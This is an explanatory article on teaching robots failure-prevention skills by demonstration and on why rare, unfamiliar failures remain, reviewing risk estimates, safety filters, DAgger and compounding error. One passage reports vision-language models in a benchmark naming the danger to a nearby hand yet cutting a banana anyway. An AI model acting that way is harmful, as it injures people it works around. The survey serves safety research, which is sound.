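# Teaching robots to prevent failures by demonstration, and the rare unfamiliar failures that remain

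## What prevention skills, rare events and unfamiliar situations are

Imitation learning programs a robot by recording a person operating it to do a task, then training software to reproduce what the person did. Engineers don't have to write a rule for every movement. Most of this training teaches the robot to complete tasks, but it can also teach precautions, such as slowing down with a full cup or clearing a hazard out of the way before starting. A robot trained to take precautions tends to fail less often in situations that resemble the recordings. There is much less reason to trust it in situations that nobody recorded, some of which are dangerous.

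An imaginary household robot can illustrate the basic ideas. It has an arm, a gripper and a couple of cameras, and it waters a houseplant next to a power strip and stirs a pot of soup on the stove. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated tasks built around hazards, includes a watering task in which the robot has to grasp the power strip and move it away before pouring. *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (Ak, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023) describes how a robot stirring soup may spill it or slide the pan off the stove, either of which can hurt people nearby.

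### How the robot learns a chore

The software that controls the arm is a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The policy takes in the latest camera images and joint positions and outputs a short movement. The movement changes the scene, and the policy runs again with new images and joint positions.

A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing a chore through the robot. Usually a person steers the arm by remote control, but a scripted program or an already trained policy can take the person's place (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what the demonstrator made it do, but it doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons. If the demonstrator moves a power strip because water near mains electricity is dangerous, the recording shows the arm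 moving the strip but not the danger that motivated the move.

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. Across the recorded pairs, the training software compares the action the policy would have produced with the action the demonstrator took, and adjusts the policy to shrink the average difference. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to teach programs to label photographs. Because training reduces an average, whatever fills most of the recordings has most of the influence. In the kitchen, a moment with boiling soup at the rim counts as much as a moment with the arm idling over the counter. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in the neural networks of self-driving cars, where standard training weights all data equally even though some data matters far more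 for safety.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large policy built on a model already trained on a large amount of images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "water the plant" and outputs robot actions. Developers hope that the earlier training will carry over to homes the robot has never worked in. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) singles out π0 and π0.5 as models intended for messy, real kitchens and bedrooms. But some things carry over more easily than others. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that recognising a new cup is not enough to work out how to grip it.

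### Preventing, detecting and recovering

Ak and colleagues divide a robot's abilities into base skills, which get a task done, and failure prevention skills, which lower the chance that something goes wrong. For example, stirring a pot is a base skill, while easing the spoon back toward the middle when it has drifted near the rim is a *prevention skill*. Their robot learned its prevention skills by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) rather than from demonstrations, but the division applies however a robot learns a skill. It is also practical because a skill that keeps a pot from sliding could be used for scraping or mashing as well as stirring.

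Detection means working out that a failure has happened or is developing. Some prevention depends on it. For example, a *risk estimate*, which is a running score of how likely a particular failure is in the near future, can trigger the move away from the rim. Other prevention does not need detection. A robot that has learned to shift the power strip every time it waters will do so even if its software detects no danger. Detecting a failure also does not, on its own, identify the cause. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement late, and it is impossible to tell which from the missed grasp alone.

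*Recovery* is behaviour that returns the robot to a workable state after an error has begun, such as pulling back a pan that has slid. The same movement can be recovery from one failure and prevention of another. For example, a robot that backs out of a bad grasp on a mug recovers from the bad grasp and prevents a drop.

A robot can detect a danger and still have no good response to it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot carrying a full container of water when a person steps into its path. The robot's usual stop works well with an empty container, but here it would throw the water at the person. A gentler stop could avoid both hitting and soaking the person, but only if the robot began it earlier.

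*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated test of household planning, sorts precautions by whether they must happen before or after a risky step. For example, the robot must move a power strip before the water comes out, and turn off the burner after the soup is done. The paper also describes a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes up the stains afterwards, a mistake that a photograph of the final scene would not show.

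### Task failure and harm

A robot that drops an empty plastic cup fails at its task but hurts nobody, while one that tips hot tea over someone's hand scalds them. An engineer who counts only dropped cups would record both events the same way.

Tsai and colleagues distinguish preventing harm from completing a task. They define harm as physical harm to people, animals, property or the robot itself, and they want the robot to prevent it even when the requested task cannot be finished. In their main example, someone asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. If the robot leaves the lamp alone and the pitcher stays upright, it has prevented harm even though it failed the task.

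A robot can also complete a task unsafely, for example by wetting a power strip while watering a plant. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore sets two goals for this chore, that the plant is watered and that it is away from the power strip during watering. Zhang and colleagues also score completion and safety separately. They give no credit for safe completion to a robot that refuses a chore it could have done safely, which seems right, since a robot that never moves would otherwise score highest.

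When a completed chore leads to an injury, it usually does so through a *hazard*, a situation that could cause harm but mostly doesn't, such as a power strip within range of the watering can. The simulation that Zhang and colleagues use checks for such hazards but does not simulate the damage, so a count of unsafe endings in such a test is not a count of injuries.

### Rare and unfamiliar

A situation is rare if it seldom comes up in the world. It is unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, if it is so unlike anything the training data represent that the data do not determine what the policy will do. People often use "rare" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, but the household robot can meet situations that are rare, unfamiliar, both or neither.

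| | Well represented in the training data | Unlike anything in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes up often** | Stirring a half-full pot on a stove like those in the recordings | Filling the watering can in a kitchen whose taps work differently from any in the recordings |
| **Comes up seldom** | A pan sliding toward the edge of the stove, which demonstrators staged on purpose dozens of times | A power strip whose cord has looped around the plant pot, so that moving the strip away pulls the pot down |

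The half-full pot belongs to the *common case*, the situations that make up most of a robot's working time and are well represented in its training data. The strange taps are a minor problem, because somebody notices on the first day that the robot hasn't filled the can, and a few new demonstrations probably fix it.

The looped cord is a worse case, because the trained precaution itself brings the pot down. The mechanism is the same as with the lamp and the pitcher. It also shows what Tsai and colleagues mean by familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations, because the robot has handled strips and pots before, but never tied together. Nothing will have drawn attention to the gap beforehand. New demonstrations with looped cords would cover only that case, and the next accident of this sort will likely involve something else.

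Rarity and unfamiliarity tend to go together, which is presumably why people confuse them. Demonstrations recorded on ordinary days will include few rare events. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the conditions of use match those of training exactly, because a finite dataset represents those inputs poorly. Staging a rare event on purpose, as with the sliding pan, makes it familiar to the robot even though it remains rare in ordinary use.

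The same authors concede that the field has no agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution. One can compare whole populations, such as laboratory and home kitchens, or ask whether there is reason to trust a single policy's output at a single moment. Large pretrained models make the term harder to define. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) asks what it could mean for something to lie outside the distribution of the internet. For a robot arm, this can be partly answered by looking at actions, since a policy may have been trained on a million pictures of power strips and still have no recorded action for one with its cord around a pot.

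A robot may still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and that even a mistake can be harmless. For example, if a car's software mistakes a new road sign for a different one that also means stop, the car still stops. The household robot may stir an oddly shaped pot perfectly well, but the training data give no good reason to count on it.

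### The long tail, and how to weigh it

The looped cord is one of many such cases, which work on self-driving cars often calls the *long tail*. Liu and Feng (2022) complain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the term has no clear definition and usually refers to a seemingly endless supply of improbable, safety-critical scenarios. For robots in general, a somewhat broader sense is more useful, covering the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together not negligible. If a household can produce a thousand kinds of oddity and each occurs once every three years on average, something odd happens nearly once a day, but the same thing rarely happens twice in a season.

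*Dash2Sim* (2026) sorts rare driving situations by whether the objects, the road layout, the behaviour of others, or the weather or light is unusual, and adds that these often occur together. Household situations depend more on what objects are for. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues mention plastic left on a stove, a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old, and they consider it infeasible to list every such case.

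*Coverage* is how much of what a robot will encounter in use is represented in its training data. It depends on what one counts. The household robot may have excellent coverage by working time, because it spends nearly all its hours on ordinary pots and plants, but it may have very little coverage by kinds of situation. Recording more ordinary work improves coverage by kinds of situation slowly because, as *Dash2Sim* notes of vehicle fleets, each additional hour consists mostly of common scenarios.

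None of this yet says how much the gaps matter. For that one needs *severity*, which is how much harm a failure does once it happens. A splash of lukewarm soup on the counter has low severity and a kitchen fire has very high severity. *Expected harm* combines severity with frequency: for each kind of failure, multiply how often it happens by how much harm it does, then add up the results. Abrecht and colleagues define risk in much the same way, as exposure times severity, and draw the consequence that rare, severe events can weigh as much as frequent, mild ones. (Ak and colleagues use the word "risk" for the probability of a coming failure alone, with no severity in it. "Risk estimate" keeps that sense here, and "expected harm" covers the product.)

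The central questions are why teaching a robot to prevent failures reduces everyday failures more than rare, unfamiliar ones, and when that difference matters for safety.

Demonstrations determine what a policy does in the situations they cover, which gives an outline of an answer to the first half of the question. Liu and Feng find that imitation does well in common driving scenarios but may fail in safety-critical ones for lack of data. The outline is incomplete, because small errors can grow during an ordinary chore and take a robot into unfamiliar situations, and a precaution learned in one kitchen, such as slowing down near an edge, might well transfer to many others.

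The second half depends on how severe the rare, unfamiliar failures are, and calculating that requires real accident figures. If these failures are mostly broken crockery, a robot that reliably moves the power strip and keeps its spoon off the rim has dealt with most of what could hurt anyone. If they include fires and scalds, the same robot could halve its spills and leave the household in nearly as much danger as before. Tsai and colleagues also worry that a more capable robot attempts more tasks and so enters more hazardous situations, with no evidence that its protection extends to them.

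## Separate prevention skills triggered by a risk estimate

If a robot can already stir a pot but sometimes spills, its engineers can retrain the whole policy to stir more cautiously, or they can leave that policy alone and add separate skills that take over the arm when a spill is close. Separate skills are easier to inspect because each precaution has its own trigger and policy, so anyone can see which failures the robot is prepared for. However, the robot has no trigger or policy for a failure that nobody listed.

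### How the parts fit together

The base skill does the chore, and each known failure has a risk estimate and a prevention skill that acts to lower that estimate. A *selector* checks the estimates at every step and gives one skill control of the arm. While all the estimates are low, the base skill stirs. If the estimate for sliding rises, the selector switches to the skill that pushes the pot back, then switches back to the base skill once the estimate falls.

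Ak and colleagues first run the base skill and watch what goes wrong. They then write a risk estimate for each failure they have seen, train a prevention skill against each estimate, and finally add the rules for switching. They keep the skills separate for two reasons. A single policy that has to satisfy many objectives tends to be mediocre at all of them, and engineers would have to retrain it for each new kind of failure. With separate skills, they can train one more and leave the others unchanged. Someone still has to notice the new failure, because the work does not cover automatic discovery of failures.

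### A robot that stirs

For most of their experiments, Ak and colleagues simulated Baxter, a humanoid robot, holding a spoon in a bowl of 40 small balls. The base skill takes in the spoon's position relative to the bowl and a clock value that tracks the stirring cycle, and outputs a small movement of the spoon. Its training reward is the distance the balls travel in 50 milliseconds, excluding balls that have left the bowl. They fixed the bowl in place for this training, so the robot could spill balls but could not move the bowl. Once they freed the bowl, it could also slide and overturn.

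Each risk estimate uses one measurement and two thresholds. The sliding estimate switches on when the bowl is more than 5 cm from its starting place and off when it is back within 2 cm. With only one threshold, small movements of the bowl around the 5 cm mark would make the robot switch back and forth between stirring and pushing. The overturning estimate switches on at a tilt of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and off at 0.1 (about 6 degrees). The spilling estimate uses the ball that sticks out of the bowl the most, and switches on when the fraction of its volume outside the bowl reaches 0.66 and off at 0.33.

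These estimates are cruder than a probability. They are either on or off, and they switch on after the bowl has moved or a ball has started over the rim. They don't account for how full the bowl is or how fast the spoon is moving.

When learning a prevention skill, the robot earns a reward of 1 at each step if the risk estimate is off and 0 if it is on. It earns nothing for stirring, so the best policy switches the estimate off quickly and keeps it off. Ordinary stirring is only occasionally dangerous and would give the robot little practice, so every training episode starts in a dangerous situation created on purpose. To practise preventing sliding, the robot starts with the bowl already out of place. To practise preventing overturning or spilling, it first pushes the spoon in a random direction until the estimate switches on.

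All of this work used reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations, but staging dangerous situations would matter just as much for a robot that learned its prevention skills from demonstrations.

The selector follows fixed rules. If several risk estimates are active at once, it deals with overturning first, then spilling, then sliding. Ak and colleagues note that a pan on a stove would need a different order, since sliding off the stove is worse than spilling. Engineers therefore have to judge in advance how severe each failure would be in each setting.

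| Version, with the bowl free to move | Stirring reward | Spills per episode | Bowl displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring skill alone | 251 | 2.2 | 0.11 m |
| Stirring skill plus three prevention skills | 160 | 0.20 | 0.05 m |
| One policy trained on all the rewards together | 127 | 0.15 | 0.022 m |

Over the 20 test episodes, this comes to 44 spills without the prevention skills and 4 with them. The stirring reward fell by 36%, because the robot spent some of its time on prevention. The drop was much larger with the bowl fixed in place, where adding just the skill against spilling cut spills from 4.55 to 0.10 per episode but reduced the stirring reward from 329 to 87.

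The single policy had 3 spills and the modular robot had 4, which is no real difference, and the single policy kept the bowl closer to its place. But it mostly moved the spoon back and forth along a short line, which barely mixes anything, so it avoided failures partly by doing little. This somewhat supports keeping the skills separate, though the evidence comes from one task and a policy trained by trial and error on a plain sum of four rewards. A single policy that learns corrections from demonstrations might do better.

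### What the list of failures left out

In the tests, the stirring skill never overturned the bowl. According to Ak and colleagues, the bowl overturned only when the skill for preventing sliding pushed on it, so one prevention skill created a hazard that another had to prevent. In a run on a real Baxter, the robot pushed the bowl back toward its place, the bowl began to tip, the skill for preventing overturning took over, and the robot then went back to stirring. This worked because the engineers knew about the problem and had trained for it. But each new prevention skill pushes objects in a new way and can interfere with the others. Going from three prevention skills to thirty would raise the number of possible handovers to check from six to 870.

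The real robot also got stuck when the bowl was more than about 70% full. It could not lower the highest ball far enough, so the spill estimate stayed on and the selector kept running the prevention skill. The robot had no *fallback*, an action to take when it should not continue, such as stopping and asking a person to remove some balls.

When bowls were very full, the spoon sometimes made balls pop out. None of the risk estimates could detect this, though the paper suggests that force sensors might. Any list of known failures has the same limitation, because a failure that isn't on the list won't cause the selector to act differently.

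The tests on the real robot had no success counts, but the robot coped when an operator moved the bowl or added and removed balls. Much of the design's appeal is that the same prevention skills might work with a different base skill, but Ak and colleagues left that question for later.

### Learning a risk estimate from labels

A threshold on tilt works because tilt is easy to measure, but it is harder to define a measurement for "the door should be shut by now" or "someone's hand is in the way". *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) has a person label camera images instead. The person guides a robot arm by hand through a task, such as opening a small door or picking up a peg, and the robot repeats the movement while a camera near its gripper films. When something looks wrong, the person stops the robot and labels the moment as risky. Images from runs without faults count as safe.

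The software shrinks each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, compresses it to 12 numbers, and adds one more number for how far the movement has progressed. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that compares new cases with stored examples, uses these 13 numbers to predict the risk. It also gives an uncertainty, which grows as the new case gets further from the examples. The risk score is the predicted risk plus the uncertainty, limited to between 0 and 1. If the score goes above 0.5, the robot pauses and asks the person to judge.

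Far from its examples, this Gaussian process predicts zero, which means safe, so very strange images would look harmless without the added uncertainty. Vanc and colleagues also had to add plain black and plain white images labelled as risky, because a model trained on a single good run would otherwise have classed everything as safe.

They trained the Gaussian process on 18 runs across three tasks. For kinds of fault that were in the training runs, its accuracy was between 92% and 99% depending on the task, and an ordinary neural network did nearly as well. But for hands and tangled cables, which were not in the training data, the Gaussian process got 85 of 100 cases right across the three tasks, and the neural network got 38.

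A learned risk estimate can therefore react to something that nobody labelled. These were fairly easy cases, though, with conspicuous objects entering a familiar view under laboratory lighting. Compressing an image to 12 numbers can blur important details, such as how far the peg has turned, and could well lose a cord looped around a plant pot. Keeping more numbers preserves more detail, but above 16 the Gaussian process became uncertain about nearly everything. Poor compression also caused false alarms. For example, when the peg vanished from the compressed image, the risk score rose above the threshold even though nothing was wrong. The robot's only response to an alarm is to pause, so a person has to deal with whatever caused it.

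A label of safe or risky also leaves out whether there is still time to act. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measure this for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. For each run in which the object falls off, they look for the last moment at which an emergency stop would have saved it. They replay the run and stop the arm halfway to the fall. If the object stays on, they try a later stop, and if it falls, an earlier one, halving the interval each time until they find the exact time step. They set the risk at that step to 0.5 and the risk at the fall to 1, and use a smooth curve to set the risk at other moments. Because they carry out each stop, the label accounts for stops that themselves throw the object off, as with the robot that had to stop suddenly while carrying a full container of water.

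A neural network then learns to predict this risk from two cameras, the arm's positions and speeds, its own recent predictions, and the object's movement relative to the tray, which is the early sign of a fall. When Shangguan and colleagues left out this relative movement in simulation, the share of alarms that were correct and in time dropped from 99.5% to 81%. The complete system reached 94% on real runs, where fewer than 2% of the failures happened without any alarm. Detectors trained only to notice departures from successful runs did much worse, because they flagged nearly every fast run as a failure.

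The prevention skill here is to slow down. The arm moves at full speed when the risk is zero and slows in proportion as the risk rises, reaching its minimum speed at a risk of 0.5. In one real run, the arm would have dropped its load after 0.86 seconds of a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the risk estimate controlling its speed, it finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. This single run doesn't show how often slowing down prevents the load from falling.

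The training data were the robot's own movements, not human demonstrations, and the test runs came from the same collection as the training runs. The method covers only a single object on a tray. Finding the last moment when prevention can still work also requires someone to repeat the failure many times, which is tedious if the robot drops a box and unacceptable if it scalds someone's hand.

### Learning a boundary from failures and near misses

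Most demonstrations show only successful runs, but Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, also use failed ones. Their intended application is assistive wheelchairs, whose users will sometimes bump into things while learning to steer. A run that ends with the wheelchair hitting a door frame was probably fine until the last metre, and they don't want to make the user mark where it went wrong.

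Their method learns a function that gives every position a safety value, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. Points on a successful run must get at least a set positive value. Points on a failed run should get −0.5 or less, but each has some *slack*, an amount by which its value may exceed that limit, and training keeps the total slack small. Where a failed run passed through the same positions as successful runs, the value stays positive, and the slack lets the failed run's points exceed their limit. The value can drop freely only where no successful run went, so the negative values fall on the part of the failed run that led to the crash.

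Prabhakar and Billard tried this on a simulated point moving past a round obstacle on a flat surface, and the negative region matched the obstacle well. Another patch came out as less safe because few successful runs had gone there. Where no run of either kind has gone, the data don't determine the value. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because they scored each successful run by its true distance from the obstacle, whereas a real user would have to rank the runs. The results were preliminary, and the wheelchair tests and formal safety guarantees were still to come.

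Some failures are too dangerous to record even once. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask users to demonstrate near misses instead. In their coffee-serving task, the user moves an arm around the stationary robot to show which distances feel too close, and tilts the cup to show which angles are too steep. A neural network learns a function, h, that is positive for states in normal demonstrations and negative for the near misses.

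It isn't enough to keep h positive, because an arm moving fast can be in a safe position and already be unable to stop. A *control barrier function* therefore also limits how quickly h may fall:

(h(next state) − h(current state)) / Δt + α(h(current state)) ≥ 0

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. For example, suppose a cup must stay a minimum distance from someone's arm, h is how many centimetres it is beyond that minimum, and α doubles its input. The robot may then close the gap at up to 40 cm per second when it has 20 cm to spare, but at no more than 4 cm per second when it has 2 cm to spare.

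The rule works as a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a failure. The filter samples a batch of actions from the robot's policy and keeps those that satisfy the rule. If too few do, it widens the search, mainly along the directions that looked unsafe, and samples again. It then averages the acceptable actions so that the movement still serves the task. If the average breaks the rule, the filter uses the acceptable action closest to the average.

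Yang and colleagues raised success from 53% to 97% and cut dangerous runs from 31% to none in a simulated task of pushing a tall block without toppling it. For a simulated car among 16 randomly moving ones, dangerous runs fell from 75% to 4% while success barely changed. They also had a real robot cut food next to a person's arm. The knife touched the arm in all ten runs without the filter and in none of the ten with it, and the robot finished nine of the filtered runs. That is a big improvement, but ten runs are too few to rule out occasional contact. A robot that touched the arm in one run out of ten on average would have about a one in three chance of getting through ten runs without contact.

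Twelve people then taught the robot to serve coffee and mostly gave it high ratings for safety. The study was too small to show whether a boundary learned from a person's own demonstrations was better than one learned from everybody's, although one participant felt that the robot with the shared boundary was aiming the cup at their face. The paper also claims strong performance with up to half the training labels wrong. This is hard to accept as stated, because if half the safe and unsafe labels are flipped at random, the labels carry no information.

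The filter needs a model that predicts where each action will lead. Such a model is available for a robot arm but not for soup, though some newer safety filters learn one. The near misses must also surround the danger, so that the robot cannot cause harm without first passing through one of them. If users only show arms approaching from the side, the filter has no boundary for a child reaching up from below. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their safety assurances as empirical, not absolute.

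### When the robot has to move a hazard first

Some precautions are extra steps before the chore, such as moving the power strip before watering. Zhang and colleagues trained one imitation policy for each of six simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task, and tested each policy on 100 new layouts. A motion-planning program produced the demonstrations, so no human skill or judgement went into them. The method used no risk estimate or separate prevention skill, and moving the hazard was recorded as the first part of the task.

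| Task | Safe success, no hazard | Safe success, hazard to move first | Gap | Expected with hazard from task length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering, harder grasp | 65% | 15% | 50 points | 42% |
| Watering, easier grasp | 79% | 20% | 59 points | 62% |
| Lighting a candle | 54% | 34% | 20 points | 29% |

The versions with a hazard also have four subtasks instead of two, which gives the robot more chances to fail. The last column gives a rough estimate of this effect. If every subtask is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, doubling the number of subtasks squares the success rate, so 65% becomes 42%. Under these assumptions, the extra length explains 23 percentage points of the 50-point gap for the harder watering task, 17 of the 59 for the easier one, and the whole gap for the candle task.

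The rest of the watering gap may have nothing to do with danger. A power strip may be harder to grasp and move than a watering can. A fairer comparison would have the robot move something harmless first, such as a book.

With the harder grasp, the main difficulty was moving the power strip, which ended up in the safe area in 37 of 100 runs. The policy also watered the plant less reliably after moving the strip, succeeding in 15 of those 37 runs, or 41%, compared with 65% when there was no strip to move. Perhaps the arm or the objects had ended up in slightly unusual positions.

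These policies skipped the precaution and still finished the chore in only 2 of the 300 runs with a hazard. More often they failed to finish, which is less worrying, though the scores don't show where the water went in a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on real demonstrations, with a disconnected power strip and a prop knife, but these runs are illustrations and have no success rates.

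### Naming a hazard without acting on it

Zhang and colleagues used five vision-language models to plan the same kinds of chores. The models chose from ready-made skills, such as grasping, pouring and asking a person for help. This is the selector's job, but no rule linked a hazard the models identified to an action against it.

In one task, the robot had to cut a banana next to someone's hand, and the right precaution was to ask for help so that the person would move their hand. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B each named the danger to the person in all 100 runs, but never asked for help and cut the banana anyway. GPT-4o also named the danger every time, but asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80. The stirring robot could not have made this mistake, because its selector always runs a prevention skill when a risk estimate is on.

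Choosing the right precaution was not enough either. In a watering test, GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard in all 100 runs, but in 52 of them its first plan included putting the power strip in a safe place without the step of picking it up. All 52 runs ended unsafely, and in 32 the robot still watered the plant.

Making a chore easier could make it less safe. When the watering can was easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini finished watering in all 100 runs instead of 64, but its safe completions fell from 36 to 0. Reminders to be careful didn't reliably help. Across four tasks, they raised GPT-4o's share of safe endings from 66% to 73% but cut its safe completions from 59% to 21%, because it left many more chores unfinished.

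All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may well plan better. Fixed rules would make the robot respond to every hazard they list, but engineers would have to write a response for each one in advance. A language model might recognise a hazard the engineers never thought of, although here the models only had to choose between electrical, fire or chemical, human-related and no hazard.

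## Teaching one policy to correct and recover from its own errors

Engineers can add recordings of corrections to a policy's own training data instead of adding separate skills around the policy. The robot then needs no list of named failures and no selector, because the policy itself has learned movements such as backing out of a bad grasp. This can remove a large share of everyday failures. However, the corrections come from errors that someone watched the robot make, or from small disturbances around ordinary work, so they mostly cover situations close to ones the robot already handles.

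### Why small errors grow

Suppose the household robot learned to stir soup by behaviour cloning, and in every recording the spoon stays within a few centimetres of the middle of the pot. The policy copies the demonstrator closely but not perfectly, so at some point the spoon drifts slightly further out than it ever did in the recordings. A skilled demonstrator rarely lets the spoon drift, so the recordings don't show how to bring it back. The policy's next error is therefore likely to be larger and to carry the spoon further out still.

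This is *compounding error*. The robot creates the unfamiliar situation itself during a common chore, even when the objects and kitchen are ordinary.

Ross and Bagnell bounded this growth in 2010. Suppose a chore takes T steps, and each step has a penalty of 0 if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly, so the total penalty is at most T. Let e be the chance, at each step, that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a situation that the demonstrator visited. In the worst case, one wrong action ruins all the remaining steps, adding a penalty of up to T. The policy has T opportunities to make that mistake, so the expected extra penalty is at most of order eT².

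For a chore of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10. The policy has roughly a 10% chance of making an error somewhere in the chore, and the bound assumes that it then loses all 100 points. A late error can affect only the steps that remain, so a more careful count gives about half as much. Doubling the length of the chore quadruples the bound. Robots often do much better than this because many errors don't affect the outcome.

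### Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to find out where the policy drifts and record what a person would do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into a procedure in 2011 and called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
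4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy on everything, and return to step 2.

If the spoon drifts toward the rim, the demonstrator says to bring it back, and the next policy trains on that correction. After enough rounds, the training data represent the situations the policy reaches by itself, so e is now its error rate in those situations. If the demonstrator could correct any single error within a few steps, each error adds only a small fixed amount, and the expected extra cost is of order eT. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.1 instead of 10, or 0.5 if each error takes five steps to correct.

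The hundredfold gap is larger than an engineer would measure, because the two error rates are measured in different situations. A policy will usually match the demonstrator less well in awkward situations than in the tidy ones of the original recordings. The improvement also depends on errors being recoverable. Once the pot is on the floor, no later action can recover the soup, so one error can again ruin all the remaining steps and the bound returns to eT².

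Step 3 is awkward for people because they have to name the exact command they would have given at each moment without controlling the arm or feeling how it responds. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues introduced a *human-gated* version, HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the policy work and takes over when it gets into a bad state. The person's actions during the takeover become training data. This also makes collection safer, since the person can stop a bad movement before it does damage if they notice in time.

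### Continuous actions make the problem harder

Ross and Bagnell's bound is based on how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. This measure suits choices from a fixed set, such as chess moves or the words of a sentence. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for such choices, training with a suitable measure of error can sometimes keep task length from mattering.

A robot arm moves by continuous amounts, so if the demonstrator would have moved the spoon 2 cm and the policy moves it 2.01 cm, the policy has chosen a different action. Such mismatches happen at practically every step, which makes e equal to 1. The bound for a 100-step chore is then 10,000, which is uninformative because the true value can't exceed 100. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these mismatches are unavoidable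 even for very simple functions that a learner can approximate arbitrarily closely.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that tiny differences between the learner's actions and the demonstrator's can have large consequences, even in systems where the effects of any disturbance die away quickly by themselves. In their proof, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which of two physical systems it is in. The demonstrator for each system keeps it steady, but acting the same way would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. Any policy that does imitate the demonstrator will destabilise one of the two systems, and its small errors will grow there.

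In this construction, the error during use grows at least in proportion to 1.05ⁿ, where n is the number of steps, until it reaches a cap. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130, and over 200 steps, about 17,000. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any policy they had trained.

This worst-case result applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory and add the same kind of randomness everywhere, which excludes many current robot policies. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if disturbances do not die away on their own, the proof covers every method that learns only from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, however elaborate the policy. A low error on the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that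 a robot will stay on course when it runs alone.

### Acting in chunks and disturbing the demonstrator

Two common practices in robot learning help with this, though their users had not fully worked out why. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse both in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

With *action chunking*, the policy observes the scene once, predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes again. This can help because an imperfect policy can amplify an error each time it reacts to it. If the system settles by itself after a disturbance, the error shrinks for a few steps before the policy reacts again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, for such systems and with long enough chunks, the error during use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations,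 however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot gets no such protection if it predicts ten actions and replans after the first.

Robot arms often meet the condition, because engineers usually have the policy output target positions and use a fast low-level controller to pull the arm toward them. But a guarantee for the arm's position may not extend to the objects it moves. For example, a pan that the robot has pushed toward the edge of the stove does not slide back by itself.

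*Noise injection* changes the demonstrations instead. The demonstrator performs some runs normally. In others, the software adds a small random offset to each command before the robot carries it out, so the arm keeps straying and the demonstrator keeps bringing it back. The recording pairs each situation with the demonstrator's intended command, without the noise. Ordinary behaviour cloning on both kinds of run then teaches the policy the corrections along with the task. The undisturbed runs are necessary because the noise shifts the path as a whole, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would learn some of that shift.

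This needs only one round of recording. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that imitating an expert closely doesn't require repeated rounds of expert feedback. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise did about as well as more complicated methods that use several rounds. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger's results sometimes suffered because its early policies performed badly and collected poor data.

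Their guarantee for noise injection assumes smooth physics and a demonstrator who can recover from every disturbance. Much of robot manipulation isn't smooth, because a gripper either touches a cup or doesn't, and a millimetre can determine whether a peg enters its hole. The noise also deliberately stays close to the original demonstrations. The robot can learn from it to steady a wobbling spoon, but the noise is very unlikely to produce an unfamiliar failure such as a cord looped around a plant pot.

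### Backing out before trying again

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, are more sceptical of corrections recorded in advance. They argue that each policy makes its own mistakes, so people who stage failures may practise the wrong ones. Their method, short for recovery and correction, uses human takeovers but specifies what the operator should do during them.

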